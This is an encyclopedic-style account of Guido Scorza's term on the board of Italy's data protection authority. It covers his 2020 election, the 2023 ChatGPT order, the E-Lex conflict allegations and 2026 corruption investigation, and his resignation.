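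Parliament also missed the December date, and then another in February 2020. At that point, Manancourt wrote, the people most often mentioned were Pasquale Stanzione, a retired law professor, and Ignazio La Russa, a right-wing politician. The lockdown caused a further delay. Soro (2020) recalled in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, when presenting the annual report on 23 June 2020, that he had already presented the previous year's report as the last of his term.

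The old board kept working despite its limited powers. In the first half of 2020 it fined three companies 11.5, 27.8 and 18 million euros (Panetta, 2020, *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*). The second fine was the highest the Garante had imposed up to then. The delay probably harmed the authority's independence more than its output, because a board that Parliament can replace at any moment has more reason to avoid annoying politicians. There is no evidence that Soro's board did so.

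Delays like this are common in Italy. Becchi's *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti* (2026) examined nine independent authorities and found that all of them had renewed their leadership late at least once in twelve years. Where the government takes part in the appointments, Becchi mostly blames governments for being slow to start. That explanation does not apply to the Garante, because Parliament elects its members without waiting for a government nomination. MediaLaws' *One Year of Work of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2020), which Scorza's co-editor Giovanni Maria Riccio co-wrote, attributes the Garante's delay to both the parties' failure to agree and the lockdown.

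### The vote of 14 July 2020

Parliament finally voted on 14 July 2020. The Chamber elected Scorza and Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, a law professor, while the Senate elected Stanzione and Agostino Ghiglia, a right-wing politician, according to IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members*. At its first meeting, on 29 July, the new board unanimously chose Stanzione as president and Cerrina Feroni as vice-president, Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente* reported.

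Votes of this kind are secret, so nobody can say exactly who supported Scorza. The Italian press has usually described him as the Five Star Movement's choice. That is plausible, since the party was in government and he was working for one of its ministers, but being its choice would not show that he took instructions from it. The question of who chose the board came up again in November 2025, when opposition parties called for the whole board to go and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni retorted that those same parties had appointed it, according to QdNapoli's *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy* (2025).

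Shortly before the vote, the former senator Vincenzo Vita warned in Blitz Quotidiano's *Autorità, Privacy e Comunicazioni* that another round of *lottizzazione*, the division of public posts among parties, would be a nightmare. He wanted the parties to publish their shortlists and parliamentary committees to question the candidates about their plans. The law already required every applicant's CV to be published, but the public cannot tell which applicants the parties are seriously considering until the parties have made their deal.

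The 2012 election had set a poor example. Two seats went to candidates of the Democratic Party and two to those of the centre-right PdL. Soro was a Democratic Party deputy and former dermatologist. Blitz Quotidiano thought that only two of the four could pass as recognised legal experts. Two smaller parties, Italia dei Valori and the Radicals, refused to vote in the Chamber, calling the election a carve-up between the larger parties.

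Still, Soro's presidency doesn't fit the critics' argument well. He was a dermatologist, but under him the Garante brought in the GDPR and imposed what were then its largest fines, and Vita himself praised it for keeping to the course set by its first president, the jurist Stefano Rodotà. The limited vote also makes some division of seats among parties almost inevitable, and the alternative could be worse, because a board chosen entirely by one majority would have less reason to stand up to the government. The better criticism is that the parties negotiate in private and may not care much whether their candidates know the subject.

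### Expertise and independence

Scorza was a strong candidate on expertise. He had practised technology law for more than 20 years, taught privacy at Roma Tre and co-edited a commentary on the GDPR. But he was less of a privacy specialist than this suggests. Of the 67 numbered publications in the CV he submitted for the selection, only four are plainly about privacy, including his 2007 comment on the Peppermint case, and many more are about consumer law and software. He separately lists three more recent works on data protection. Few lawyers could have matched his knowledge of how technology companies and the state's digital services worked.

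However, Scorza did not bring the computing expertise that the board lacked. MediaLaws described the new board as two law professors, a lawyer and a politician. Scorza had nearly studied engineering and had worked among programmers for three years, but this experience, though useful, was not what the 1,700 academics had asked for. Panetta, a privacy lawyer who had once worked at the Garante, suggested that the authority make up for this by hiring computer scientists, along with economists, philosophers and others.

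Scorza's independence is harder to judge, because Article 153 does not specify how distant a candidate must be from business or government. He had advised companies on data protection and came to the board more or less directly from the government. Having worked for a government does not make someone subservient to it, and Scorza had spent years opposing governments of different political leanings. But the Garante gives opinions on the government's digital projects, and some of these grew out of work he had been involved in. A member could step aside in such cases, but one who always did so would contribute little on the subjects he knew best.

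In 2022, Scorza was the rapporteur for the Garante's opinion on a digital platform for paying out public benefits, which meant he presented the case to the rest of the board. The minister for innovation, whose predecessor Scorza had advised two years earlier, had requested the opinion.

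## On the Garante's board, 2020 to 2026

Scorza served about five and a half years of his non-renewable seven-year term, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*.

### One vote in four

A board member can do very little alone, because the Garante's staff investigate a case, a rapporteur presents it, and the board decides. Each published decision begins by naming the people at the meeting. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 18 dicembre 2025* (2025), from Scorza's last weeks on the board, lists all four members and the secretary general, who runs the staff. The decisions don't show how anyone voted, so the public can usually tell whether Scorza took part in a decision but not whether he agreed with it.

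He probably had more influence than his single vote gave him. When he was rapporteur, he framed the case for colleagues who mostly knew the technology industry less well than he did. He also explained the board's decisions in interviews, columns and his *Garantismi* commentaries. This made him one of the Garante's best-known members, and people tended to credit or blame him personally for the four-member board's decisions.

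### The order against ChatGPT

In the best-known of these decisions, on 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal ground for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT, and did nothing to check users' ages. Stanzione signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the board then ratified it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, which included a proper notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company 15 million euros. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and contested it in court.

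Scorza defended the order in the press as a decision about how a company had obtained people's data, not about whether Italians should have AI. That was strictly true, though OpenAI could hardly have run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. Others criticised the Garante's priorities. Aliprandi (2025), in *Stefano Rodotà (appositamente richiamato dall’Aldilà mentre giocava a scacchi)*, a mailing-list thread, asked why the Garante could block ChatGPT in two days but take years over Phica.net, a site where men shared pictures of women without their consent. Another list member, Giacomo Tesio, complained that hospitals were sending patients' data through Gmail, and that a single email from the Garante would have stopped most of this. These complaints don't make the ChatGPT order wrong, and the service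 was back within a month with better safeguards. But the critics were right that nobody outside the Garante could tell how it chose which cases to hurry.

### Report's broadcasts

By 2025 that question had become more hostile, with critics asking whose benefit the board was hurrying for. In July a dossier attacking Scorza circulated among privacy lawyers. Its author used the name of Rodotà, the Garante's late first president, as a pseudonym. Scorza told the mailing list that he would not comment on the dossier in public. He objected to answering colleagues who hid behind a pseudonym, thought some passages defamed him, and resented the use of Rodotà's memory.

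The accusations reached a national audience through Report, an investigative programme presented by Sigfrido Ranucci on the public channel Rai 3. Report and the Garante were already in dispute because the programme had broadcast a recorded conversation between Gennaro Sangiuliano, a former culture minister, and his wife, and Sangiuliano had complained. RAI, the public broadcaster, argued that viewers needed to hear the wife's tone to judge whether family pressure had influenced the minister's decisions. The Garante rejected this argument on 23 October 2025 and imposed a fine of 150,000 euros.

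Ranucci had suggested that the authority was being used to punish his programme. In a statement of 24 October on behalf of the whole board, Garante Privacy (2025) called this completely unfounded and said it could look like an attempt to influence the board's decisions on two complaints against Report. Neither side was neutral, since Report was investigating an authority that regulated it and had just punished it. This is a reason to judge the allegations by their content rather than by who made them.

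The first episode aired on 2 November and the second a week later. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025), Report accused the board of conflicts of interest, closeness to politicians and unjustified expenses. The allegations against Ghiglia concerned his relations with Brothers of Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, and Report linked those relations to the fine over the Sangiuliano recording. Stanzione was accused over his relations with the family of Sangiuliano's lawyer and with a private university.

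The allegation against Scorza concerned E-Lex, his old law firm. *Report* said that about a dozen companies and public bodies that E-Lex assisted had cases before the Garante. *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, a newspaper Scorza had once written for, was also pursuing the story. Its article of 18 November, which the mailing-list thread reproduces at length, gives two examples.

One case involves a data breach in May 2023 at ASL 1 Abruzzo, a public health authority. The stolen records included information about patients with HIV and about abortions that women had not disclosed to their families. While the Garante was investigating, ASL 1 hired E-Lex for 129,500 euros. In February 2025 the Garante only reprimanded ASL 1, although it had fined a health authority in Naples 30,000 euros over a similar attack. The contrast looks bad, but it may reflect differences that newspaper summaries leave out, such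 as how well the data was protected beforehand. The E-Lex fee was also more than four times the Naples fine, which would have made it an expensive way to buy leniency.

In the other example, an official of a transport union filed a complaint in July 2023 on behalf of 2,000 former Alitalia workers. He asked whether Alitalia could lawfully pass the workers' personal data to its successor, ITA Airways, without their consent. The workers hoped the answer would help them show in the labour courts that the two airlines were one business. Il Fatto Quotidiano reported that the board had still not discussed the complaint after 853 days, while dismissal letters were going out.

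Scorza answered that he had cut his ties with E-Lex in 2020, when he joined the board. When the newspaper pointed out that the Rome bar's register had listed an E-Lex email address for him until a few weeks earlier, he replied that he had not opened that mailbox since leaving the firm. An old address in a register is weak evidence that he was still reading the mail. It matters much more whether he sat on cases in which E-Lex was acting, and the published lists of members present would largely settle that for each case.

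### Calls for the board to resign

On 12 November the Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement and the Green and Left Alliance demanded the immediate replacement of the whole board, according to QdNapoli. The Democratic Party's leader, Elly Schlein, said that Report had revealed an opaque system and that trust could not be rebuilt without a fresh start. The board included Scorza, whom the press described as Five Star's own choice.

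Meloni replied that the government had no power to dismiss the board and that its members would have to decide for themselves. She said it was ridiculous to suggest that a board chosen by the Democratic Party and Five Star was taking orders from the right, and that those parties could perhaps have chosen better. She was willing to discuss a new law on appointments. Giuseppe Conte, Five Star's leader, responded that she had not worried about competence when she exchanged messages with Ghiglia. Meloni was right about the law, but Parliament had spread the seats across parties, and her reply did not address Ghiglia's ties to her own party.

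Angelo Fanizza, whose appointment as secretary general the Garante had announced on 10 October, was trying to find out who was leaking documents. On 4 November, two days after the first broadcast, he asked the head of the IT department to extract employees' emails and records of their access to the network and shared folders. The head of IT security told the staff about the request and objected that it was unlawful. Staff then met and voted unanimously to call for the whole board to resign. The board did not resign, but Fanizza did that evening, and Luigi Montuori, a manager at the Garante, replaced him.

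The board said it had known nothing about the request. Il Sole 24 Ore reported on 22 November that Report had obtained a recording in which Fanizza told the staff that he had not been acting on his own initiative. Ghiglia said the board had asked Fanizza to look for the leak by lawful means and had learned of his letter only during the meeting with the staff. The two accounts could both be true, since a board can order an inquiry without approving the method. Still, the episode was awkward for an authority that fines other employers for monitoring their workers, though nothing in it singles out Scorza.

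Report, in a preview of its 30 November episode, and Il Fatto Quotidiano said that all four board members, including Scorza, had entered the Garante's offices on 1 November, the day before the first broadcast, with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) denied this in a press release dated 29 November. It said that only Scorza had gone in, alone, between 11:00 and 11:10, and that he had left a few minutes later. It also said that no board member had authorised outsiders to enter or to carry out any "clean-up operation", and that Scorza could prove his movements. It asked the newspaper for a correction. Inventing such a precise denial would be risky, because entry records or cameras could easily contradict it, but it remains the board's own account.

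### The searches of 15 January 2026

The dispute publicly became a criminal matter on 15 January 2026, when the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's finance police, searched the Garante's headquarters on behalf of the Rome public prosecutor (Prima Pagina News, 2026). The police seized phones and computers, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Finance searches at the headquarters of the Privacy Guarantor*. All four members were under investigation on suspicion of embezzlement and corruption. Prosecutors are still gathering evidence, and no court has ruled on whether anyone committed a crime.

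In the suspected embezzlement, prosecutors believe the four members acted together to claim public money for spending unrelated to their work, Cimmarusti reports in *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*. Prosecutors had not yet calculated a total. They also suspect misuse of an official car.

The suspicion of corruption involves ITA Airways. The Garante had found irregularities in how the airline monitored communications and kept its data-processing records. Prosecutors suspect that the board imposed a purely formal penalty and that its members received "Volare" executive-class cards worth 6,000 euros each in return. According to the documents, ITA's data protection officer in 2022 and 2023, responsible for checking its compliance with the GDPR, was a lawyer from E-Lex, where Scorza's wife was still a partner.

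The E-Lex connection is the only part of this that sets Scorza apart from his colleagues, and it weakens his answer about cutting his ties. Leaving a partnership ends a lawyer's own share in the firm, but not a close relative's. The connection could be a reason he should have stayed out of decisions about ITA, but it does not show that he influenced one, and it would not explain why the other members agreed to a light penalty. To explain that, the prosecutors rely on the cards, which they say all four board members received. Scorza denied any responsibility for the alleged conduct.

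Another part of the file concerns Stanzione alone. The finance police were looking into the lease on his flat in Rome, where the rent had risen, or was about to rise, from 2,900 to 3,700 euros a month. They were also examining whether a nearby bed and breakfast owned by his daughters' company had any connection with his expenses. Stanzione told reporters he was calm.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported that prosecutors also suspected personal relationships had led to lenient treatment of companies, and that the case centred on a possible 44 million euro fine against Meta. According to Ranucci, the case concerned Ray-Ban Stories, Meta's first smart glasses. Pietro Paolo Gilardino's Verfassungsblog commentary *Independence as Immunity* (2026) says that the Garante drastically reduced the proposed fine and that the whole penalty then lapsed because the procedure had taken too long.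 Gilardino calls such cases "silent corruption", since delay can help a company as much as a bribe while leaving much less of a trail.

The effect on Meta may well be the same whether or not the delay was deliberate. But "corruption" implies intent, which delay alone can't prove, because overworked authorities also miss deadlines. Scorza had sat on an advisory committee for Facebook's training centre in Rome before 2020, but none of these accounts links the delay to him in particular.

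Gilardino argues more broadly that EU law carefully protects data protection authorities from outside pressure but gives the public little protection from the authorities themselves. He proposes regular reviews by other countries' authorities and a European ombudsman to investigate complaints about members' ethics and finances, but not their decisions on privacy. The proposals make sense whether or not the prosecutors' allegations are true. His case for them is less careful, because within a week of the searches he was treating those allegations as "empirical evidence of a systemic failure".

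### Scorza's resignation

Scorza first said he would stay, but a few days after the searches he sent Stanzione and the secretary general his irrevocable resignation. The day before, he had published a video rejecting the accusations. In his written statement, he said he was leaving in the "absolute certainty" that he bore no responsibility for what he was accused of. He called his decision right and necessary for the institution but unjust in substance and in how it had come about.

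His reason for leaving was public trust. He argued that privacy is a fragile right, because the people who most need it often don't know its value and the powerful dislike it. An authority that defends it, he argued, must have the public's confidence, not just deserve it. He thought people would eventually understand that the crisis was not due to mistakes by those who worked at the Garante, but that the authority could not wait until then.

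He called both the journalistic and judicial inquiries "right, useful, and democratically valuable", and said he had done so dozens of times. But he thought a mature democracy should not let inquiries cripple an independent authority before anyone had established responsibility. He blamed this on sensational reporting of other people's investigations, social media algorithms that reward extreme messages, politicians looking for easy attention, and the public itself, but not on the investigators.

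Ghiglia had argued the opposite in November, saying that independent board members could not resign over a television programme that had targeted them. This is a serious argument, since otherwise any company or party with a loud enough campaign could remove a regulator it disliked. It is weaker once prosecutors are involved. If the Garante needed new faces to regain trust, as Scorza argued, one resignation out of four was unlikely to be enough. He did not ask the others to follow him, and wished them luck in continuing their work.

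### Since January 2026

The other three members remained in office, and only they appear in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026). Garante Privacy's full annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), still lists Scorza because it covers a year in which he was a member. The press summary, *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), names only the other three.

In June the administrative court of Lazio ruled partly in Report's favour in a dispute over the Garante's expenses. The programme had asked for records going back to September 2020, and the Garante had supplied only tables of totals. The court ordered it to release detailed spending for 2024 by the president, the board and the secretary general, including credit card statements, according to Punto Informatico's *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy*. It held that totals did not let the public see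 how officials had used public money. The court rejected Report's three other requests, which the Garante presented as confirmation that it had mostly acted correctly. The Garante was considering an appeal against the order to release the 2024 records.

Days later the press reported that the Court of Auditors, which can make officials repay misspent public money, was seeking about 11,000 euros from the four members for 2021 (Ottopagine, *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio*, 2026). The court claimed only for 2021 because the time limit for that year was about to expire, so claims for later years may follow. Many taxi receipts did not show the route or any connection with official business. Another item, purchases from a well-known Roman butcher, concerned Stanzione. Ottopagine does not say how much of the 11,000 euros is Scorza's, and the members could still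 reply.

The sums in the criminal investigation are larger. Investigators calculated that the board's costs rose by 46% between 2021 and 2024, though Covid restrictions limited travel in 2021 and costs would have risen afterwards anyway. They were examining spending on luxury hotels, official dinners, laundry and fitness services, and a 2023 trip to Japan that cost about 80,000 euros, nearly half of it for flights. These expenses are more damaging than the overall increase, but Ottopagine rarely says who incurred them. The hotel bills came from members who lived outside Rome, so they probably weren't Scorza's, since he had long practised there.

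In June the criminal investigation was still open. Ottopagine describes it as an embezzlement inquiry and doesn't mention corruption, though that doesn't necessarily mean prosecutors have dropped that part.

Radiocor reported that when Stanzione asked Parliament on 2 July to elect a fourth member, he said the Garante needed one to protect people's rights as well as possible. The board can still work without a fourth member, and it can no longer split evenly when all three members are present. But two members can now outvote the third, and the board has lost its specialist in technology law. On 14 July 2026, six years to the day after Parliament elected Scorza, the same three members adopted Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on adapting Italian law to the EU's AI regulation, the kind of subject he would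 have been expected to handle. The board's term ends on 29 July 2027, so the parties may be tempted to leave his seat empty and bargain over all four seats together.

Scorza did not name a new job when he resigned. He ended his statement by promising to remain on the side of rights and freedoms "with different roles and responsibilities". He posted it under the tag "#cosedaexgarante", roughly "things from a former Garante", which suggests that he meant to keep commenting.
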